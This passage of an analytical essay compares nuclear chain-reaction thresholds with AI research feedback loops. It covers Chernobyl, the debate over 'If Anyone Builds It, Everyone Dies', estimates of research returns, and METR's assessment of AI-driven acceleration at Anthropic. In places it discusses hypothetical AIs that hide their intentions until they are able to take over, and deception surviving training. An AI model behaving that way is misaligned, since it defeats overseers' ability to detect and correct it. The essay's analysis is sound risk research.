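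Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing section. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully, and as they started to move, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, so the shutdown at first raised k there. The IAEA's advisers thought this was probably decisive but could not say for certain what started the surge. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, denied in Nuclear Engineering International that the pumps had started it. He wrote that the water flow fell by only 10% over 36 seconds and that the automatic regulator coped without any rise in power. If he was right, the rods played an even larger part in the surge.

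The operators had little reason to expect any of this. They knew they should keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but thought the rule was there to keep the power evenly spread. They did not know it also limited the effect of steam. The computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

Other people did know about the problems. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had revealed weaknesses in the same type of reactor. In 1983, staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that inserting the rods could raise k. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes to the rods, but never made them. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

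Chernobyl is therefore only partly an example of missing understanding. Some engineers understood the fault in the rods three years before the accident, but their knowledge did not lead to a repair or reach the operators in a usable form. The IAEA report blames weak regulation, too little independent review and poor operating procedures. These are problems for inspectors and rulebooks, which the supplement plays down. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that paperwork cannot replace understanding, but Chernobyl shows that institutions must also act on what is understood.

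### The dialogue about warm bricks

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a Chicago without Fermi, in which nobody knows why uranium bricks grow warmer when stacked together. Two characters with names from Galileo's dialogues discuss whether to add more. Salviati sees the warming as a sign of a self-reinforcing process, and says that mathematical models of such processes tend to explode if pushed far enough. Simplicio answers that every real process runs into a limit. Salviati replies that the limit may not be low, just as a bullet's speed has a limit but can still be high enough to pierce skin.

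Salviati is right about limits but judges the models too quickly, because a reaction's behaviour above its threshold depends on how its own growth changes k. If k starts at 1.001 and falls by 0.0001 for every 1% rise in power, it returns to 1 and growth stops once power has risen by 10%. If k instead rises at the same rate, it reaches 1.0065, the edge of prompt criticality, once power has risen by 55%. Only the second reaction runs away, although both are self-reinforcing and have a threshold at k = 1.

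Most power reactors behave like the first one. Their water slows neutrons as well as carrying away heat, so boiling lowers k. Operators of TRIGA research reactors push k past prompt criticality on purpose. Power shoots up, the fuel heats, and the heat brings k back down within a fraction of a second. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns against drawing too much from Chernobyl, since few countries use RBMK reactors.

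A feedback loop in AI research could likewise stall, as the loops in optimizing compilers and EURISKO did. Self-reinforcement is a reason to look for a dangerous threshold, but it does not show that one exists.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Simplicio's last argument is that there is no reason to worry yet, because scientists cannot agree where the threshold lies. Salviati answers that if many leading scientists warn of a lethal explosion, their inability to say when it would happen should make people more worried. A narrow safe range may exist, but people should work out the science before they add more bricks.

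This advice is sound if a threshold certainly lies ahead. Suppose it is equally likely to be at any of the next 50 layers. The next layer has a 2% chance of being fatal, and after 25 harmless layers, the one after that has a 4% chance. Someone who knew the threshold was at the 40th layer could add 39 without any risk.

Simplicio could have given a much better answer by saying that the scientists may not know whether a threshold exists. If the chance of one somewhere in those 50 layers is only 10%, the next layer has a 0.2% chance of being fatal. After 25 harmless layers, the risk from the next one is still about 0.2%, but the chance that any threshold lies ahead has fallen to about 5%. Each harmless layer is then some evidence against Salviati. Stopping also means giving up whatever the bricks were good for, and warnings of catastrophe are often wrong. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it,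 Everyone Dies review* (2025) cites Malthus's predictions about population, the Y2K computer bug and Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, though the reviewer adds that someone with such a record can still be right.

Simplicio could also propose adding bricks slowly and measuring after each layer, as the crew did in Chicago. That works only if the measurements show that the threshold is near before the pile reaches it. Even a 0.2% risk per layer would be far too high if the explosion could kill everyone and the bricks were merely useful. Ignorance is a good reason for caution when so much is at stake, but how much caution it justifies depends on how likely it is that the threshold exists. The only evidence Salviati offers for the threshold is the scientists' warnings.

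### How narrow the margin is

Yudkowsky and Soares write that a reaction has to become more and more powerful before it really works, and that it explodes if it goes only 0.65% further. The figure is right for k, but k does not measure power. A reactor running steadily has a k of 1 whether it produces half a watt or 250 million watts. To increase the power, an operator raises k slightly above 1, waits, and brings it back to 1.

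A small margin in k can also be fairly wide in practice. Using up Chicago Pile-1's margin would have taken five or six more layers, about a tenth of what the crew had already built. A reactor that exceeds that margin may destroy itself and contaminate a large area, but it does not explode like an atomic bomb.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote one of the more detailed replies to the book, *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He complains that the book describes accidents with reactors and spacecraft but never mentions the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that came back. More than 400 power reactors now operate within the narrow margin. That record counts against any suggestion that a small margin makes disaster likely, though it fits the book's argument that people can manage a small margin when they understand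 it.

Chernobyl still supports the claim that the gap between useless and lethal can be tiny. About a minute before the explosion, Unit 4 was producing too little power for the planned test. This one example shows that such gaps exist, but nobody has measured a comparable gap for AI or identified what quantity to measure it in.

### What AI developers understand

The claim about missing understanding is the best supported of the three. Developers choose how to train a model, and the training then adjusts billions of numbers inside it. They cannot work out from those numbers how the model will behave in a new situation, whereas Fermi could calculate the effect of moving a cadmium strip. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine Asterisk, points out that AI has followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it (*More Was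 Possible*, 2025). But these laws mainly forecast a model's average prediction error, and are little help in predicting what it would do if it had an opportunity to deceive its developers.

Barak thinks the authors exaggerate the difference between designed systems and grown ones. Nobody fully understands Microsoft Windows, which has tens of millions of lines of code, yet people can use and change it. He adds that hundreds of millions of people use AI, which they would not do if its developers could not shape it well. This is good evidence about ordinary use but weaker evidence about an AI that looks for ways around its controls, since attackers keep finding flaws in Windows that its makers missed.

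In the comments on his review, Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change Yudkowsky's expectations. One commenter wanted to see either models that almost never fail at safety tasks within their abilities or a full human explanation of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by later standards. Someone else warned that driving failure rates towards zero could give a false appearance of progress, presumably because developers might be removing only the failures they could see.

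Fermi did not start with complete understanding either, and much of what he understood came from small test piles. The history therefore also supports learning about powerful AI by studying weaker systems. However, the xenon problem at Hanford showed that small piles did not reveal everything about large ones.

### One real test

In this argument, the threshold for AI is the point where failure becomes fatal. In the "Before" period, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. In the "After" period, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Developers need methods that work After, but they can test them only Before.

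Collier objects that if AI improves gradually, people will get more than one attempt. She thinks the book's argument needs a radical discontinuity that Yudkowsky and Soares barely mention and never defend. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff. Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, sides with him, using the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. People might have only one chance to deflect it, however much they had learned from earlier space flights. In the comments, Collier conceded that some of her wording had been too strong, but she still thought the story required "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level general AI and earlier systems.

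Paul Christiano had already agreed that people have to make AI safe on the first critical try, but he did not agree that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. This dispute tends to mix the two ideas. The philosopher Will MacAskill quotes him in a review that the LessWrong post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* (2025) reproduces in part. Chicago Pile-1 fits Christiano's position well, because it worked the first time after months of subcritical tests.

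Barak expects a long series of models, each a little more capable than the last, with visible failures that grow in size. If this ends badly, he thinks people will have had many chances to prevent it and missed them all. Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress does not remove the difference between failures people can learn from and situations where "failure kills the observer". People must still apply what they learned from the survivable failures to those situations.

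Unlike uranium, an AI may behave differently once it has the chance to do harm. An AI that is too weak to take over has little to gain by trying, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do later. The supplement to the book compares this to testing a co-worker, Bob, as mock dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. Bob may behave well in the town only because the townspeople can still throw him out.

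Another commenter on Barak's review described a case in which gradual progress would not help. Suppose AIs above a certain level of ability can reliably hide their intentions, but taking over requires a much higher level. Developers could then study deceptive AIs only below the first level, but their methods would have to work up to the second. The Chicago equivalent would be a neutron count that stopped rising at layer 40 while the threshold stayed near layer 56.

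Barak thinks it very unlikely that AIs would hide their aims perfectly while failing at other tasks. That is reasonable for the first AIs that try to deceive people, which will probably be bad at it. It is less reassuring if developers train away only the deception they catch, since what remains would be harder to find. Gradual progress gives people more chances to notice a problem, but the signs may not stay visible.

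### A tested theory and an untested one

The 2025 argument uses Chicago Pile-1 both to show how understanding keeps people safe and to suggest that AI may have a similar threshold. These uses conflict. Fermi was confident in his threshold because of measurements of uranium and graphite, so his success is no evidence for a threshold in anything else, and beryllium, Szilard's first candidate for a chain reaction, had none.

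If nobody understands AI well enough to predict its behaviour, that also limits how confidently anyone can predict disaster. MacAskill made a similar point in a comment on Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Defenders of the book had said that current safety research was relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asked how they could be so sure it was insufficient, especially if future researchers had more time and help from AI. He described the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, for example 1% to 40%. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also considers the case unproven.

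A commenter reversed MacAskill's question, asking why anyone should be confident that the research will be sufficient. It is fair to ask this of people who want to build superhuman AI, just as Salviati can fairly ask Simplicio to show that the next brick is safe. But the book's title makes a much stronger claim than Salviati does. To show that extinction is nearly certain, Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on their separate arguments about what goals an AI would acquire and what it could do to achieve them.

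## 2024 to 2026: looking for a measurable k in AI research

The argument over thresholds in 2025 did not settle what to measure to find one. Yudkowsky borrowed k from physics for his three scenarios of 2013, but researchers who fit models to data on AI progress mostly use another number, the returns parameter r. Both have a threshold at 1, but AI research with r just below 1 would keep advancing, whereas a chain reaction with k just below 1 dies out.

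### Two growth equations

If k is close to 1, the number of neutrons N changes at the rate

dN/dt = (k − 1)N/T

where T is the generation time. Each generation changes the number by a fraction k − 1, and 1/T generations fit into a unit of time. The threshold at k = 1 therefore separates decay from exponential growth with a fixed doubling time.

Common models of AI research use

dA/dt = cAʳ

where A is some measure of AI capability and c is a positive number that sets the pace. Since the right-hand side is always positive, A never falls. What r determines is whether progress keeps up with exponential growth. At r = 1, A grows exponentially. Below 1 it grows more slowly than that, and above 1 it grows faster and reaches infinity at a finite date, which on a graph is a vertical asymptote.

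In the table, A starts at 1 and c is 0.69 a year, so that A doubles every year when r is 1.

| r | After 1 year | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 14 | 77 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 1.2 | 2.1 | 5.1 | about 370 | infinite after 7.2 years |

As with k, the differences are small at first. But even with r at 0.8, AI would be 77 times as capable after ten years, by whatever measure A represents.

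A chain reaction with a constant k is the special case in which r equals 1 and c equals (k − 1)/T. This is true of both a pile and a bomb. A bomb has a much higher k and a far shorter generation time, but each fission still leads to k more, however many neutrons are present. If r were above 1, AI research would speed up in a way that no chain reaction with a constant k does.

This is also the main objection to using k for AI. Adding neutrons to a pile does not change k, whereas a more capable AI may be better at research and so change its own rate of improvement. In the second equation, the growth rate of A is cAʳ⁻¹, so a 1% rise in A changes the growth rate by about (r − 1)%. The closest nuclear counterpart of r is how k responds to a reactor's power. At Chernobyl, more power boiled more water and raised k, which resembles r above 1. In most power reactors, boiling lowers k, which resembles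 r below 1. The match is loose because boiling can stop a reactor's power from growing, while r below 1 makes the growth rate of A fall but never reach zero.

### Where r comes from

The usual derivation starts from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ measures the returns to adding researchers, and is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 1.6. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once A has quadrupled.

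Now suppose that AI can do the research as well as people can, and let A be the efficiency of its software, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. With a fixed amount of computing power C, the number of AI researchers is C × A. Putting this in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

so r = 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 if λ is larger than β, in other words if the extra researchers that each software gain makes available more than offset the growing difficulty of finding the next gain. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2, as in the bottom row of the table.

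Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, define r as λ/β instead. This ratio also exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but away from 1 the two definitions give different values. In the same example, λ/β is 1.4. The ratio is easier to estimate because, if research effort grows at a steady rate for long enough, A ends up growing λ/β times as fast. All the estimates below are of λ/β.

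*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) likewise models AI that can do research as well as a human and becomes cheaper to run. Toby Ord of Oxford University points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the explosion is in the amount of AI labour, and that nothing in the equations makes the AI more intelligent. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself smarter. But more copies are not always a good substitute for intelligence, since any number of copies of a weak model like GPT-2 would achieve little.

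Models of this kind also describe a situation that hasn't arrived. Their explosive results depend on AI taking over an entire process. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on LessWrong, discusses the economist Tom Cunningham's point that AI can do research on its own and still run into diminishing returns, so employing people as well is still worthwhile.

### Estimates from past research

Erdil and colleagues tested ways of estimating λ/β on American productivity, computer chess and several other kinds of software. For chess they used Stockfish, a free, frequently updated program. They measured its progress from 2013 to 2024 by how much less computing power each new version needed to play equally well. Efficiency rose fairly steadily, apart from a jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network.

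The research effort that went into this is much harder to measure. One could count only the people working on leading chess programs, or everyone working on programs that play games. Suppose efficiency grew by 20% a year while the smaller group grew by 20% and the larger one by 10%. The ratio of efficiency growth to growth in researchers would be 1 with the smaller group and 2 with the larger. In new fields the narrow count often grows much faster than the broad one, because it starts from almost nothing.

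Erdil and colleagues also suggest a minimum test for any measure of research effort: it should explain the data better than assuming that effort makes no difference (λ = 0). They found that often none of the available measures passes. Nobody seriously thinks that software improves without effort, so a failure reflects problems with the data more than it reflects how research works. Even so, researchers in many fields cannot estimate λ/β with any reliability.

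In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued from empirical evidence that the feedback from automating AI research could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI are more doubtful. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they estimated λ/β for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. The central estimates were all above 1, and the one for language models was the highest, but the uncertainty was so large that the ranges extended below that threshold.

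They also tried a more direct measure for language models, based on OpenAI's computing power and staff from 2022 to 2025. The figures are annual growth rates with continuous compounding, so a rate of 1.1 means roughly tripling in a year.

| Quantity | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1.1 |
| Spending on computing power | 1.3 |
| Staff | 0.85 |

To combine the last two rows into one measure of effort, Ho and Whitfill weighted computing power by its share of research spending, which they guessed was about two-thirds. Effort then grew at about 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15, and

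λ/β = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This is just below the threshold, and a small error would be enough to put the true value above it. OpenAI's researchers also build on ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. If effort in the wider field grew at 0.9 a year, λ/β would be 1.2. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software efficiency grew at a constant rate, although reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have made it grow faster.

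The physicists of 1939 had a similar problem with natural uranium, where an error of a few per cent could put k on either side of 1. They could try purer materials in test piles, but AI researchers have had to rely mainly on historical records, which is why Ho and Whitfill call for experiments.

### Whether scarce computing power holds r down

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. If AI suddenly supplied a million excellent researchers, they would still have to share the existing chips.

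Ho and Whitfill illustrate the effect with a standard formula from economics, in which research effort is proportional to

K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

where K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour. Multiplying the labour by 1,000 while K stays the same increases effort only tenfold. For a loop that runs on software alone, this cuts λ/β to a third of its value. The estimate of 0.96 would become 0.32, and an estimate would have to be above 3 to stay above the threshold. None of theirs was.

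Even this formula may overstate the chance of a software explosion, because it assumes that more labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. If sustained progress requires growth in both, computing power eventually limits the pace of research, and there is no software explosion however large λ/β is.

However, better software may also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If it halves the computing power needed for each test, the same chips can run twice as many tests, and the shortage matters less. This works only if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, since a test at the full scale of a leading model uses a large share of any company's chips. Ho and Whitfill propose checking how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. They also propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much each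 group discovers.

The argument about computing power matters at least as much as the original estimates, because the correction for it is larger than most of the differences between them. But the figure of 0.32 depends on a guess about spending shares and on a formula that nobody has tested for research with thousands of times more labour than today, so it should not be treated as a measurement.

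### Generation time

In August 2026 Ord argued that these models leave out the time each trip round the loop takes. The equation for dA/dt treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped produce the next, but a company has to design, train and test a model before using it for research. Ord calls this delay the "generation time", a term borrowed from the study of chain reactions, populations and epidemics.

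The delay makes a large difference in the most explosive cases. If r = 2 and A and c both start at 1, then dA/dt = A², and in the continuous model A becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the same gains instead arrive once a year, each step adds A² to A. A is then only 2 after one year, and the next four steps take it to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is still far faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of steps fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

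A vertical asymptote therefore requires infinitely many steps in a finite time, which is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI did all the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed would double the speed of the AI researchers too, and so halve the time until the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the total would be

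2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The same arithmetic applies to the software engineers in Yudkowsky's 2008 example. After ten doublings, the next would take 17 hours, and after twenty it would take about a minute. No chip factory could work that fast, so the pattern would have to end well before the four years were over.

A vertical asymptote also requires the generation time to shrink fast enough that infinitely many steps fit into a finite time. If the steps took 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time would grow without limit, though very slowly. A thousand steps would take about 7.5 years and a million about 14. No gain per step, however large, could then produce a vertical asymptote. If the generation time shrinks fast enough, the gains can even get smaller from one step to the next, as long as their total has no upper limit.

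Ord compares two loops that show how sharp this condition is. In the first, the nth step takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2 to the power A, but A has no vertical asymptote. In the second, the nth step takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A, but A does have an asymptote. The distinction seems to matter less in practice than in mathematics. If A starts at 1, the first loop raises it to a 620-digit number in just over two years. The second takes about a century to reach that number, and in its first 50 years A rises by only about 69.

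Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year. He does not claim that avoiding an asymptote makes AI safe. A nuclear bomb has no asymptote either, since its neutrons multiply only exponentially until it blows apart.

### How short a generation could get

Different parts of AI research have very different generation times. Ord puts the generation time at decades for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips, months for finding a better way to train a model, and seconds for improving the software that surrounds a finished one. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* also puts the shortest delays in software and the longest in building new chip factories. It predicts that AI will take over the software loop first. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction between prompt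 and delayed gains in 2013.

The fastest loops probably cannot go far alone. An AI that keeps rewriting its surrounding software while the model inside stays the same would soon run out of useful changes. Ord therefore expects the generation time to reach a minimum. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example could take less than a month, the first five would take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, a total of nearly four years, and make computers 32 times as fast. After that, their speed would double every month, increasing by a factor of 4,096 in the following year.

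Ord thinks progress could well go through four phases: exponential growth at human speed, acceleration as AI shortens the loop, exponential growth at machine speed, and then a levelling off as AI approaches some limit. On this view, r would look greater than 1 during the acceleration, but not after the generation time reached its minimum. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

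### Why local measurements cannot settle it

Fermi could plot the inverse of his neutron count and see where it would reach zero because he knew from theory what shape the curve should have. Measuring r for a while would be enough in the same way if the equation dA/dt = cAʳ were known to be right, but it is only a convenient form. Whether growth has a vertical asymptote depends on how fast A grows at every later level, including levels that no AI has reached. Measurements over one range can't settle this, because growth can speed up or slow down later.

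Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the standard models, any growth that speeds up like this leads to an asymptote. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure would never become infinite. He concludes that a measured r above 1 is evidence for an explosion and one below 1 is evidence against it, but that neither is conclusive. Near the threshold, where most of the estimates lie, the outcome also depends on differences in r too small for the available measurements to detect.

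AI researchers also have no agreed unit of intelligence, whereas physicists could count neutrons. Chess ratings, for example, have an arbitrary scale. When a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially, so r is 0 if A is the rating and 1 if A is the odds. Ord shows that the condition for an asymptote is the same on both scales, because if one measure grows without limit, so does the other. But the value of r depends partly on which scale the researcher picked, while k is a physical property of a given pile.

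### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the best evidence so far about whether the loop is running. Its staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

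The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index, maintained by Epoch AI, that combines many tests of ability into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It adds that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

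*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

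Anthropic's unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once and then continued at the old pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone looking only at the company's public models could see that pattern. He also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

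METR's staff were confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. They guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and reported that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

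### How much faster the researchers are

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, used the result to estimate how much AI was speeding up the researchers themselves. She reasons that overall capability depends on both software and computing power. If only software progress sped up, it would have to go two to three times as fast for capability to improve twice as fast. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers also have to keep working faster to maintain the new pace, because they use up the easier ideas sooner, so she estimates a speed-up in labour of roughly tenfold.

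This agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their speed-up at about 12 times. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate is sensitive to the weight given to computing power. If that weight were two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, labour would have to rise by the cube of the software speed-up, or 8 to 27 times, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

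Another METR researcher, Kwa (2026), used code output to address the question. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this does not imply eight times as much research. Kwa calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding tools alone must have more than doubled a researcher's productivity. He noted that some colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

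### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic described AI's effect on the speed of its research as large but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. It put the speedup factor at just under 2, a central estimate that Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees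 that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Cotra read METR's figures as showing that observed progress was already enough to meet it.

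A factor of 2 is a sensible place for a company to stop and think, but Anthropic chose that number, and nothing in the mechanism changes there. The threshold in Fermi's reactor, k = 1, was set by physics.

### From a speed-up to r

Cotra warns in the essay's subtitle that superintelligence could arrive within a year "if acceleration compounds". The value of r is meant to show whether it does, but a doubled pace is consistent with both possibilities.

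In Jones's equation, the growth rate of A is δL^λ A^(−β). If λ is 0.5 and AI suddenly quadruples research labour, the growth rate doubles at once, whatever β is. If AI then does all the research, so that labour grows in proportion to A, another tenfold rise in A multiplies the growth rate by 10^(0.5−β), so growth speeds up only if β is below 0.5.

| β | r = 1 + λ − β | Pace at first | Pace after A rises tenfold |
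|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 2 times the old rate | 3.2 times |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 2 times the old rate | 1.0 times |

The acceleration continues if β is 0.3 but disappears if β is 0.8. The pace doubles at the beginning in both cases, so measuring it only then would not distinguish them.

The speed of the change also suggests that METR was seeing something other than r. If AI already did all the research and r were 1.2, the growth rate would double only after A had risen 32-fold. That would take about three years at the threefold yearly gain in software efficiency that Ho and Whitfill used. AI taking over a larger share of the work more easily explains a doubling within roughly one year, but that share cannot exceed 100%.

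A speed-up can also have causes outside the loop. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models. A new training method like the one behind these models can speed up progress whether or not AI helped invent it. METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration is evidence against an outside cause being the main one in 2026, but outsiders cannot see the data behind the estimate.

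The doubled pace also does not show whether each generation of models brought a larger gain or arrived sooner. Faster growth in a nuclear pile could likewise come from more neutrons per generation or from shorter generations, but the Chicago physicists could tell which because they had measured the delayed neutrons.

Measuring r properly would require the growth rate at several levels of capability, with AI's share of the work and the supply of computing power either held constant or accounted for. Capability measurements are also becoming less reliable. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were rising quickly and getting harder to measure.
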